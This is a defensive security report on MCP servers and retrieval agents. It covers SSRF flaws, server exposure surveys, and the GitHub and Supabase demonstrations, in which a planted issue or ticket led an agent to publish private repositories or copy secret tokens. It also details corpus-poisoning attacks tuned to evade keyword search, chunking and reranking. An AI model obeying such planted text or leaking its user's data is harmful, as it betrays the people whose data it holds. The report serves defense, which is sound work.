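General web readers usually block private addresses, which organisations reserve for internal use. To do this reliably, a server has to check where the request will actually go, but several have used weaker checks. The mcp-webresearch server checked only the address's protocol, such as `https`, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-62118 · Mzxrai · Mcp-Webresearch* (2026). Hostile text could get an agent to open an internal page in the server's browser, and the server would return any credentials on the page to the model.

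An MCP server for CKAN, which governments use for open-data portals, needed two fixes. The first blocked numeric internal addresses, but OSV's *CVE-2026-53509* describes how a caller could still reach the server's own machine by using an alternative name for it. The SearXNG search server had a broader version of the same problem. GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026) explains that it checked the domain name against a list of forbidden names but never looked up the numeric address behind it. An attacker could therefore point an unlisted domain at an internal machine, and the server's default web setup required no login.

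A server that looks up an address and checks it before connecting is still vulnerable to DNS rebinding. The domain name system (DNS) converts names into numeric addresses, and whoever owns a domain controls the answer. An attacker can return a harmless public address when the server checks the name and an internal one a moment later when the server connects. The server can prevent this by connecting to the same numeric address it checked. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an Internet-Draft, also recommends checking at the moment of connection.

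Even developers who know about these tricks make mistakes. In December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* reported a flaw in the two separate functions that mcp-fetch-server used to check a web address and the IP address behind it. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.2. The Model Context Protocol guide advises developers not to write such checks by hand, because an IP address can be written in several notations and home-made code often misses some of them.

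A retrieval server that follows redirects needs to check the address at every step. According to VulDB's *dmitryglhf mcp-url-downloader 0.1.0 Server-Side Request Forgery*, mcp-url-downloader looked up the first address and correctly blocked private ranges, but then followed redirects without checking them. An attacker needed only a public page that redirected to an internal one. The project had not responded to the report when GitLab's *CVE-2026-7158* (2026) was last updated in May. Refusing all redirects would be simpler, but it would break many ordinary links, since websites use redirects when they move pages.

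An outbound proxy is a separate program that checks the server's outgoing requests and blocks those to internal destinations, so one forgotten check in a tool matters less. The proxy protects only the traffic that goes through it, so the operator also needs network rules that block direct connections. However, a retrieval server needs to contact at least one internal machine, the data store. If the rules allow that connection for the whole server, an attacker may be able to use `fetch` to contact the store as well. The support company could avoid this by running the page fetcher as a separate program, with no credentials and no route to the internal network.

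Requiring a login reduces the number of possible attackers but doesn't fix the flaw, and at the support company every customer has a valid token. In n8n-mcp, a server for the workflow tool n8n, any caller with a valid token could make the server fetch an arbitrary address and return the contents, according to Corgea's *n8n-mcp has authenticated SSRF via instance-URL header in multi-tenant HTTP mode*. The danger was greatest where several tenants shared one installation.

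### How many servers are exposed

Counts of exposed MCP servers often mix three properties. A server is reachable if a stranger on the internet can connect to it, unauthenticated if it offers its tools without a login, and exploitable if a caller can use its tools to cause harm. OpenAI's public documentation server is reachable and unauthenticated on purpose, and neither is a flaw.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026, four days after the company began scanning for them, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Much of that increase probably came from the scanners finding servers that already existed.

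Many servers in public directories do not respond. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote servers. These were all 29 in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial directory and hosting service, split equally among its most used, moderately used and little-used entries. Only 76 accepted a connection within five seconds. Of those, 63 required a login, six failed later in the connection and seven were open.

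Sohail ran a security scanner on the seven servers and found nothing, but the scanner checked for hostile instructions in tool descriptions, not for SSRF. Seven servers would also be too few to support a general conclusion. More usefully, Sohail found that 53 of 56 reachable servers on Smithery's hosting platform required logins, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. This suggests that a platform's default settings protect more servers than the choices of individual operators, although careful operators may also prefer such platforms. The study appeared in September 2026, but Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, before the two most recent revisions of the protocol.

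Internet scans find a much higher share of servers without logins than directory surveys do. CloudSEK, a security company, cites a survey by another company, Knostic, that found 1,862 exposed servers and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools without a login. In December 2025 the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers with no authorization controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). The results probably differ because a directory lists servers that somebody meant to publish, while a scan also finds test servers and internal tools exposed by accident.

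To find exploitable servers, researchers have to examine what the tools do. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the source code of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools in *Agent Smith in Action*. Their software, SCAN-MCP, first matches each tool's name to the code that runs when an agent calls it. A language model then looks for paths from a caller's input to a dangerous operation, and conventional software rejects any proposed path that doesn't fit the code. The attacker in their threat model is a remote user with no special privileges who can call an honest server's tools, much like the support company's hostile caller.

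SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports. Zha and colleagues checked 150 of them, from 100 servers, by trying the attack in an isolated environment, and 124 worked (82.7%). If that share held for all the reports, about 22,400 would be real. The reports cover running commands, reading files and other faults as well as SSRF, and one server can account for many of them, so the total can't show what share of servers is vulnerable. The researchers worked from copies of public code and never contacted a running server, so some of the faulty code may never have been put into use.

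Nearly a third of the reports, 8,422, involved several tools on the same server. In one example, a tool for running commands refuses forbidden ones, but a caller can use a second tool to write the forbidden command into a file and then have the first tool run it. The researchers confirmed 19 such chains, and the last tool in each chain did not produce the same effect by itself. An operator who tests each tool separately would miss these faults.

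The most quoted figure for SSRF itself comes from the security company BlueRock, which found it in 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers. CloudTweaks (2026) cautions that this figure covers one pattern in one set of servers and is not an industry-wide rate. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that another company, Backslash, examined about 7,000 servers in June 2025 and found severe flaws in only around 70. The two companies counted different things, and neither number is a safe estimate of the chance that a particular server is vulnerable. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports a count of verified flaws, spread over 118 servers, which avoids false alarms but isn't a rate either.

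OX Security's survey is the largest by number of listings and has the least to do with exploitable flaws. The company collected 15,465 listings from public registries and found 5,095 distinct hostnames after removing duplicates. OX's research team lead described the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), a partner contribution that promotes the company's report and webinar. The article puts the number of registries at five, while Muncaster names three. OX sells security products, so it benefits if readers find the results alarming.

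OX found that 15.6% of the hostnames, about 795, led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. That could matter to a company with rules about where its data may go, but it isn't a security flaw. The locations of these machines also may not show where the data goes. In Sohail's sample, 65 of the 76 reachable servers used Cloudflare's network, which relays traffic to machines elsewhere. Another 0.45% of OX's hostnames, about 23, used services that typically connect a personal computer to the internet.

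OX found that about 2.3% of the hostnames no longer worked, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. This is OX's smallest result but its most worrying, because anyone who bought one of these domains would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server, and could answer them with anything.

| Survey | What it examined | Reachable | Unauthenticated | Exploitable |
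|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Internet scan | 12,520, later over 21,000 | No count here | Not a test of flaws |
| Sohail | 179 listed servers | 76 | 7 | No hostile tool descriptions in the 7 open servers |
| Knostic, cited by CloudSEK | Internet scan | 1,862 | All 119 checked | Not a test of flaws |
| Zha and colleagues | Code of 10,121 servers | Not tested | Not tested | 124 of 150 checked reports |
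| OX Security | 5,095 hostnames | About 2.3% did not resolve | No count here | Six domains open to takeover |

Multiplying these shares would not give the number of servers at risk, because each survey used a different sample. Not every attack depends on all of the categories, either. A server on a company's internal network is unreachable from the internet, but an employee's agent can call it. If a hostile page leads that agent to request an internal address through the server, the attacker never has to connect to the server.

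## Planted tickets and issues that make an agent leak private data

An attacker who can't access someone's private data can sometimes leave text where an agent with access will read it, as two demonstrations from 2025 showed. In one, an agent read an issue planted on the code-hosting site GitHub and published details of its user's private projects. In the other, a customer's support ticket could lead an agent to copy a table of secret access tokens into the reply. Neither MCP server was malicious. The agents' users had only asked to see open issues or recent tickets, so the attackers didn't need a search engine to rank their text highly.

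### An issue on a public project

The GitHub case comes from Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). The company, which sells security tools for agents, set up an account with several repositories (GitHub's stores of code and documents). One, which held a Pacman game, was public, and the others were private. The account's owner had connected it to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server.

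Anyone on GitHub can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. The researchers played the attacker and opened one on the Pacman project. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) shows part of its text in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, and it reads like a friendly suggestion. The researchers complained that the project's author deserves more recognition, said the author doesn't care about privacy, and asked for a section about the author based on all their other repositories.

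The owner then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the project's open issues. The agent followed the instructions in the hostile issue. It read the private repositories and described them in a public pull request, or proposed change, on the Pacman project. The pull request also revealed the owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. An attentive owner could have noticed that the agent, asked only to look at issues, was reading other repositories and publishing something. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would work today, because Invariant Labs gives no success rate and newer models have replaced Claude 4 Opus.

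### What GitHub changed

Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching its server, because the server has no bug, but GitHub has added several protections anyway.

In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access keys. The server blocks a call that contains one, although most users can override the block. The scan would not have stopped the Pacman pull request, because a salary doesn't look like an access key. GitHub acknowledges that the scan won't stop leaks of other data.

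In December, GitHub (2025) began removing hidden text from issues and pull requests before they reach the model. The filter strips invisible characters, unsafe HTML and parts of code blocks that aren't displayed. This helps users who read an issue before giving it to an agent, because the agent now sees roughly what they saw. But the Pacman issue was written in ordinary visible English, so the filter would not have removed it.

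The same release added an opt-in lockdown mode. In public repositories, it limits the agent to text from people with push access, who can change the project's code. If the mode works as GitHub describes, it would have kept the hostile issue from the agent. But strangers write many of the issues on a public project, and the owner often wants an agent to read those. On its reference page, GitHub lists sorting issues and detecting spam among the jobs for which users can turn lockdown off if the workflow has other safety controls.

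Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a small test of lockdown mode on a repository where the tester had no push access. Requests for an outsider's issue and for an issue by someone who probably had push access both returned errors, because the tester's token couldn't look up other people's permissions. The mode failed safely by withholding both issues, but the test doesn't show that it can distinguish trusted authors from strangers.

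Lockdown mode's check, which is meant to protect against a confused deputy, has also had a confused-deputy bug. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026), when one server instance handled several users over HTTP, it ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials.

The new option to load individual tools also offers some protection. A user who only needs to read files and pull requests can load two tools instead of the 27 in the full groups. GitHub recommends this mainly to save space in the model's context, but an agent with only those two tools has no GitHub tool for publishing anything.

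Invariant Labs recommends a rule that limits each session to one repository. Software between the agent and the server blocks a tool call if it names a different repository from the previous call. This would have stopped the Pacman attack at the first private repository, even if no one recognised the issue as hostile. It would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories. Tools that search a whole account would need a separate rule, because their calls may not name a repository.

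By default, then, an outsider's visible instructions can still reach an agent that can read private repositories and write to public ones.

### A ticket that asked for a table

Supabase hosts databases for software developers, and its MCP server lets a coding agent query them. The security company General Analysis tested the server with a customer support system. Willison (2025) quotes the company's description of the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

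Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes three levels of access in the test system. Row-level security rules in the database limited customers to creating their own tickets and messages. Support staff could read and answer tickets but couldn't open sensitive tables. The developer's agent, in the code editor Cursor, connected with the `service_role` key, which is exempt from row-level security, so the agent could run any query on any table.

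The attacker filed a ticket as an ordinary customer and wrote instructions in it for the coding agent to read a private table called `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. When the developer asked for the latest tickets, the agent could take that text as a command and follow it. The attacker could then read the table's contents by reopening the ticket.

The same ticket would have done little harm in the support staff's own application, because even a gullible person reading it couldn't have opened the tokens table. Both of the ordinary ways to reach the data had sensible limits. The agent added a third way without those limits, and then used it while processing text from the most restricted user.

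General Analysis wrote that the agent's access bypassed row-level security. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) denies that MCP bypasses these rules, but concedes that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the database applied its rules and those rules exempted the agent's key.

### What Supabase changed

By September 2025 Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data through MCP. It had begun wrapping query results in text that warns the model not to follow instructions inside them, and experimented with models that detect dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". Its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of a real service. Supabase admits in the same article that many of its users build their applications directly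 on production databases, and those users are most at risk.

For people who connect real data anyway, Supabase recommends using read-only mode and restricting the server to one project, though neither is required. According to Supabase's setup instructions, connection addresses copied from its dashboard include both settings. If a user omits the project setting, the agent can access every project in the organisation.

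Supabase enforces read-only mode by running queries as a database user that can't write. This is stronger than relying on the MCP server to keep each query harmless, because the database still rejects a write that gets past the server. Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, now archived, put each query inside a read-only transaction, but Datadog Security Labs found a flaw that let callers run arbitrary SQL through the server.

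Until August 2026, a Supabase personal access token could do anything its owner's account could do (Supabase, 2026). Users can now limit new tokens to chosen projects and permissions, and these limits determine which MCP tools an agent can call. But Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* shows that the `execute_sql` tool needs only a general permission to read the database. A token can therefore block an agent from a whole project but not from a single table. Users can also still create full-access tokens, which cover even projects created later.

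Another change in August makes every agent query run with the employee's existing role, so the agent has no more access than the employee. Supabase (2026) offers this to business customers who use Claude and the sign-in service Okta. The change wouldn't help a developer whose role can already read everything.

The attack remains possible wherever an agent with broad permissions reads tickets and can write replies. In its current setup guide, Supabase uses almost the same ticket as its example of prompt injection, calls the warning text "not foolproof", and asks users to review every tool call. Supabase also warns that users tire of approving calls, and that an attacker may push the revealing part of a call off the screen.

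### Why nothing refused the requests

| | GitHub | Supabase |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | Any GitHub user | A customer who could use only their own tickets |
| Who triggered the reading | The repository's owner, asking about open issues | A developer, asking for the latest tickets |
| Which credential the agent used | The owner's, for public and private repositories | A `service_role` key, for every table |
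| Where the data left | A pull request on the public project | A new message in the attacker's ticket |

GitHub received a valid token and a request to read the token owner's repositories, then a request to open a pull request on the owner's project. The owner was entitled to do both. In the Supabase case, the key permitted both the read and the write, and Pomerium points out that the agent violated no database permission.

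Authentication and authorisation don't establish who came up with a request. The agent combined one party's instructions with another party's permissions, like the compiler in the original confused deputy story. The MCP server couldn't detect this because it happened in the model's context, and the server received only an ordinary tool call.

The NSA correctly attributes the GitHub problem to blanket access across public and private repositories. But it describes "malicious or compromised tools" reading and publishing the data, and the tools in this demonstration were neither. A company that carefully vetted GitHub's server before installing it would have found nothing wrong and would still have been vulnerable.

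### Taking away one element at a time

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that are dangerous together:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- an ability to communicate with the outside world that could carry data to the attacker

Willison claims that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into stealing its user's data, and that removing any one prevents the theft. In both demonstrations, a single server provided all three. More often, users create the combination by connecting several servers to one host, which MCP encourages.

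**Without private data**, the GitHub agent could still have followed the instructions in the issue, but it would have had nothing secret to publish. A token limited to the Pacman repository would have kept private data out of its reach. In the Supabase case, the developer could have used a test database with invented records. Removing private data is harder when an agent answers real tickets, because the tickets are private. Even if the agent couldn't open `integration_tokens`, an attacker could submit a ticket telling it to copy other customers' tickets into the reply.

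**Without untrusted content**, neither attack could have started. GitHub's lockdown mode aims to keep such content out, but a support agent has to read customers' tickets. Outsiders' text also turns up in places that look internal, such as a company's issue tracker. Willison (2025) describes a similar demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs against Cursor, using the issue tracker Jira. Companies often connect Jira to Zendesk, a customer support service, so that incoming support emails can appear as Jira tickets. Lockdown mode's check on authors can fail in the same way, because a program with push access that copies customers' emails into GitHub issues counts as a trusted author.

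**Without a way to send data out**, the agent could still have read the private data, but the attacker wouldn't have received it. Willison thinks this element is usually the easiest to remove, and vendors have usually fixed such attacks by blocking the route the data took. Supabase's read-only mode stops the agent from writing into the ticket, and a GitHub agent with only read tools can't open a pull request.

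But the agent may have other ways to send data. A tool that fetches web pages can send stolen data in the address it requests. A chat application can do the same when it displays an image from an attacker's site, since loading the image sends its full address to that site. Developers often limit images to a list of trusted sites, but Willison's talk describes how a researcher got around such a list in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The list allowed all addresses under a Microsoft Teams domain, and one of those could forward requests elsewhere.

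Willison's claim therefore holds for both demonstrations, as long as the whole agent lacks the element. Read-only mode on the Supabase server removes one way for data to leave, but the developer may have connected a mail server that provides another. The operator of a retrieval server can't see the host's other tools. Users can, but Willison thinks it unreasonable to expect them to understand the danger of each combination.

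Supabase's article restates the trifecta in a way that loses this advantage. Its "technical" version lists a model that understands natural language, automatic tool calls and access to private data. Almost every useful agent has all three. The list omits the attacker's text and the channel for sending data out, the elements that lockdown mode and read-only mode remove.

The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison notes that if an agent can cause damage without leaking data, exposure to hostile instructions may be enough to make it do so. Ma and colleagues, for example, demonstrated a database deletion that required hostile text and a powerful credential but no way to send data out.

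### How much authority database servers request

Both agents had far more access than their users' requests required. Listing one project's issues doesn't require access to every private repository, nor does listing tickets require access to tokens. Ma and colleagues' survey suggests that this is normal, since 81.5% of 254 database servers requested more authority than their code evidently needed.

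The researchers started with 10,862 MCP servers in two public collections, found 272 that use SQL databases, and could retrieve 254 of those. They classified both the access each server requested and the operations in its code as reading, writing or administration, which includes deleting whole tables. They counted access as excessive when the requested level was higher than the level the code used. One server recommended a superuser account, which has unlimited rights, although its code only read three tables describing the database.

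This method can't detect the excess access that matters most for retrieval. If a server reads only one table but asks to read every table, both count as reading, so the survey finds no excess. The share of setup instructions that ask for unnecessary access of any kind could be higher than 81.5%.

The researchers also found real-looking credentials in the code of 46 repositories (18.1%), after excluding placeholders. These included 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings, which contain everything a program needs to log in to a database. One server used a root password written in its code if the administrator forgot to set another. An attacker who finds a working password this way and can reach the database doesn't need to trick an agent.

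### A ceiling for each server process

Ma and colleagues' defence, MAP, gives each server process a maximum access level of READONLY, WRITE or ADMIN, from lowest to highest. This maximum doesn't depend on the process's database credential, so a root password can't raise it. MAP allows a database command only if the command requires no more than that level. The command must then also pass the database's usual checks.

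An administrator specifies which processes to monitor, for instance by program name and user ID, and sets their ceilings. MAP runs its checks inside the Linux kernel. When a monitored process sends a message to a database, MAP finds the SQL command in it and classifies the command by its first keyword. `SELECT` counts as reading, `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE` as writing, and `DROP` as administration. If the command exceeds the ceiling, the kernel blocks it. Because the check runs outside the MCP server, it still works if an attacker has taken over the server process.

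In tests, MAP made the right decision for every combination of three ceilings and eight SQL operations. The researchers got 123 of the 254 servers to run, and every legitimate operation they tried still worked. When they repeated the deletion attack against a server with a read-only ceiling, the ordinary report succeeded and the deletion never reached the database.

| Measure | Effect of MAP |
|---|---|
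| Mean query time | 28 microseconds longer (4.4%) |
| Slowest 1% of queries (99th percentile) | 725 microseconds longer (39.6%) |
| Median throughput | From 1,418 to 1,225 queries a second (13.6% lower) |
| Memory | About 10.5 MiB |

A user waiting for a model's answer wouldn't notice either delay. The lower throughput matters more, because a database already running near its limit would need extra capacity.

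MAP's check is deliberately simple. It treats any first keyword it doesn't recognise as administration, so it would block a legitimate report that begins with `WITH`, a common way to start a complex query. PostgreSQL also accepts several commands in one message, so a check of the first keyword could miss a deletion that follows a harmless read. MAP lets messages in unsupported formats through without checking them. The administrator also has to control the machine that runs the MCP server, so a customer using Supabase's hosted server couldn't install MAP there.

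Some servers also need a high ceiling on their access. Of the 47 that requested root or similar access, 33 could run queries in the researchers' tests. Eleven of those 33 contained administrative operations and received an ADMIN ceiling, which blocks nothing.

### What a ceiling lets through

With a read-only ceiling, the agent in the Supabase demonstration could still have read `integration_tokens`, because secret and public tables are both read with `SELECT`. MAP would have blocked the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket, so the attacker could not have retrieved them through the database. But the tokens would already be in the model's context, and the agent could send them elsewhere with another tool.

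If the agent's job includes answering tickets, the server needs a WRITE ceiling. With that ceiling, MAP would have allowed both steps, and the attack would still have worked. Ma and colleagues leave it to the database to control which tables and rows a command may read.

Giving each server its own minimal database account can settle part of that decision. Ma and colleagues call this a strong baseline. The support agent's account could read tickets and add replies but not access `integration_tokens`, so the database would refuse the attacker's first request. This takes more work than giving every server the same connection string, because someone has to create the accounts, keep their permissions up to date and configure each server to use the right one. If several servers share an account, the database can't tell them apart. MAP's ceilings are useful mainly in that situation or when an account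 is badly configured.

An account with minimal privileges still exposes other customers' tickets, because the agent needs the ticket table to do its job. A row-level rule can prevent this by limiting each session to the records of the customer whose ticket the agent is handling. Hostile text in that ticket could then extract only the attacker's own records. Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session follows the same idea.

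The table compares these controls against three requests an attacker might plant in a ticket, assuming the agent has no other way to send data out.

| Control | Delete a whole table | Copy the tokens into a reply | Copy another customer's ticket into a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP with a read-only ceiling | Blocked | Read allowed, reply blocked | Read allowed, reply blocked |
| MAP with a write ceiling | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
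| Minimal account that can read tickets and reply | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Minimal account with a rule for one customer per session | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The row-level rule works only if the agent can't change which customer it applies to. Developers sometimes store the customer's identity in a database session setting. If the agent can run any SQL, an attacker could plant text instructing it to change that setting first. A fixed tool that returns the current customer's tickets is safer than `execute_sql` because the server's code sets the identity and writes the query.

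The rule would also make the hypothetical support company's agent less useful. Old tickets are in the knowledge base because one customer's solution often helps another, and an agent limited to one customer's tickets couldn't look up how staff solved the same problem for other customers. Staff could copy solutions into shared articles without the customers' details, but they would have to check that they hadn't also copied an attacker's instructions.

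## False or hostile documents in the searched collection

In the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations, the agents were certain to read the planted text, but reaching an agent through search is harder. An agent that searches the support company's 50,000 chunks sees only the five or ten closest matches, so a hostile document must be among them to have any effect. Researchers use the term corpus poisoning for placing false or hostile text in a collection so that searches return it.

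An attacker may want to spread false information rather than steal data. Suppose a competitor opens a free account with the support company and files a ticket about failed invoice exports. The competitor falsely adds that support staff have confirmed there is no fix and that customers should expect to lose old invoices. The ticket contains no command, but a customer's agent that finds it may report the claim as fact, and may keep repeating it if it saves the claim to its memory.

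### The chain an attack has to complete

Poisoning works only if four things happen:

1. The attacker gets the text into the collection (W, for written).
2. A search returns it for the question the attacker has in mind (R).
3. Any later selection keeps it, so that it reaches the model (K).
4. The model adopts it in its answer or its actions (A).

The overall success rate is the product of the four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

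P(success) = P(W) × P(R | W) × P(K | W, R) × P(A | W, R, K)

Suppose the company's ticket form accepts everything, a search returns the false ticket for 60% of questions about exports, the next stage keeps it half the time, and the model repeats the claim in half of the remaining cases. The attack then succeeds for 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15% of those questions. *ShieldRAG* (2026) and *ToxicRAG* (2026) use a shorter chain with two steps, retrieval and adoption.

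Researchers nearly always insert the text themselves, which sets P(W) to 1. Their success rates therefore apply to an attacker who has already got past any login, moderator or editor. Multiplying factors from different experiments is also risky, because the passages that survive a strict selection usually look most like good answers, and a model may adopt them more readily than planted text in general.

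### Thirteen words on a public page

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured retrieval and adoption separately. Deep-research agents run many web searches on a question and write a report with citations. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, to three open systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink). Between 17% and 23% of the addresses these systems retrieved were on sites where users write the content, mainly Reddit. The systems also kept retrieving the same pages for differently worded questions, so an attacker doesn't have to predict the wording.

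For each topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that a system retrieved most often and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business. They edited the search results before the agent received them, so the words never appeared on the web. A typical search snippet had about 25 words, so the addition was roughly a third of what the agent saw from that page.

With one altered page, the planted words reached Co-STORM in 60.6% of runs, and its report mentioned the invented name in 30.7%. No report mentioned the name without this exposure, so the rates fit together exactly:

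P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure) = 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307

| System | Pages altered | Exposure | Mention, if exposed | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

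The 38–51% range in the paper's abstract counts only runs in which the agent received the altered snippet. Across all runs with one altered page, the range was 22–37%. OmniThink was the hardest to fool because it keeps only the passages most similar to each part of its report, and this extra selection sometimes dropped the planted words.

Snippets are an easy target because they give the agent little else to read. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end. Diluting the planted text in this way helped only a little. With three altered pages, the rate of mention after exposure was 9 to 12 points lower in each system than with snippets, falling to 52.5% for Co-STORM.

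The search made a bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues also asked Co-STORM 460 questions about dietary supplements and similar substances, adapted from real Reddit posts. These questions were more varied, so fewer searches led to the altered page, and exposure was only 21.5%. The overall mention rate dropped to 10%, but the rate after exposure was 46.5%, close to the earlier figure.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so current models may adopt planted claims less often. The researchers couldn't test commercial systems without posting false text on the live web. They did find that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports led to user-written sites, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's product. An attacker who relies on Reddit would therefore have far fewer opportunities to influence OpenAI's product.

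### Adding keyword search

The retrieval described so far mostly compares meanings. Many operators combine this approach, called vector search, with an ordinary keyword search. A common formula is

score = α × v + (1 − α) × b

where v is the similarity in meaning, b is the keyword match, and α sets the balance. The software first rescales both to run from 0 to 1.

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested whether this keeps poisoned documents out of a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. Each attack planted two documents. The first was mostly harmless and linked an everyday subject to the attacker's subject, and the second contained the harmful advice. A program then adjusted their wording so that the search software would measure their meaning as closer to the target query.

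With vector search alone, both documents reached the top five results in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). With keyword matching added, none of the 50 pairs did, even when keywords made up only 30% of the score. The program had improved the documents' similarity in meaning but not given them enough of the query's words.

Thornton then adapted the attack to both kinds of search, and both documents reached the results in all 25 trials at every balance tested. By a stricter measure, which also requires the documents to stay out of the results for most unrelated queries, the adapted attack succeeded in 20–44% of trials. The original attack on vector search succeeded in 6% of cases by the same measure. Thornton instead compares the 20–44% with the original 38%, which counts only joint retrieval, and this makes combined search look as if it still limits a skilled attacker somewhat.

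The adapted attack competed with a sample of 2,000 documents instead of the full collection, so the increase from 6% doesn't mean that keyword search made things worse. Combined search stopped an attack that ignored keywords, but the experiment gives no good reason to think it would stop an attack that takes them into account.

Even the original attack worked in a different collection, a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles. Both planted documents reached the results in all 25 trials, with or without keywords, probably because few encyclopedia articles compete with a document about bypassing a login. The attack failed only the stricter measure, because the documents also appeared for unrelated questions. Thornton's advice to give keywords at least half the weight is also doubtful, since the adapted attack succeeded most often when keywords had 70% of the weight (11 of 25 trials) and least often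 when they had 30% (5 of 25).

A much simpler attack gets past combined search by repeating the user's query. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added a single document containing the full query to each of two science collections. The document reached the top ten for every query in one collection and for 88.9% of queries in the other.

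Attackers seldom know a query's exact wording, particularly when a model writes it, but knowing part of it can be enough. For each of 162 longer queries (about 11 useful words), the researchers planted five documents containing two words chosen at random from the query. At least one of the five reached the top ten results in 39.5% of cases, rising to 89.5% when the documents contained four words from the query. The experiment tested only retrieval, with no model reading the results. The rates are still worrying for the support company, because customers report the same faults in the same few words and "invoice export error" is easy to guess.

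Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting any document that repeated nearly all of the query's distinctive words, which removed the full copies. The filter barely affected honest searches on the first collection, but it halved their ranking quality on the second, from 0.267 to 0.134 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect. Queries in the second collection have only two or three useful words, so good documents often contain them all. A stricter filter that rejected documents with four matching words ruined honest searches on both collections.

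### What chunking and reranking remove

Many systems pass the first results to a reranker, a slower model that processes the query and each passage together and selects the best few. It can detect when a passage shares the query's subject but doesn't answer it.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that cutting documents into chunks and reranking them can greatly reduce the success of poisoning attacks. They tested PoisonedRAG, an early attack on which much of this research builds, on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 88.2% of the time when it received the search results directly. When the system also chunked and reranked the documents, the rate fell to 13.3%. The success rates of two more recent attacks fell from over 90% to 15.1% and 32.2%.

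Chunking weakens these attacks because they depend on the whole document. One part matches the query and another contains the false answer, and chunking can separate them. The researchers measured this effect by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the query by the whole document's. With chunks of 128 characters, PoisonedRAG's median ratio was 0.32, and rerankers reliably promoted a chunk only when the ratio was above about 0.70.

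They then designed an attack called CRCP to survive both chunking and reranking. It makes each part of the document self-contained and tests the wording against many possible chunk boundaries and a stand-in for the system's reranker. CRCP kept a median of 0.81 of its similarity at the same chunk size. Its success rate with GPT-4o was 92.8% without chunking and reranking and 92.2% with them.

Chunking would probably protect the support company less than the older attacks' collapse suggests. A 128-character chunk is about twenty words, while the company's chunks may run to several paragraphs. With 512-character chunks, PoisonedRAG already kept about 0.7 of its similarity. A short ticket would fit in one chunk and not be split.

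### A false answer still looks like an answer

Planted text can be a false statement that the model accepts as evidence, or an instruction that it obeys. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) uses the term "corpus poisoning" only for misleading evidence. It treats prompt injection and backdoors as separate attacks, where a backdoor takes effect only when a query contains a chosen trigger. The distinction matters because a defence can work well against misleading evidence but poorly against prompt injection, or the reverse.

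Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds against the same reranker in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*. They planted five documents for each question and had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answer from the top five passages.

| Planted text | Success without reranker | Success with reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction to give the attacker's answer | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| Plausible false passage | 37.0% | 27.6% |
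| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
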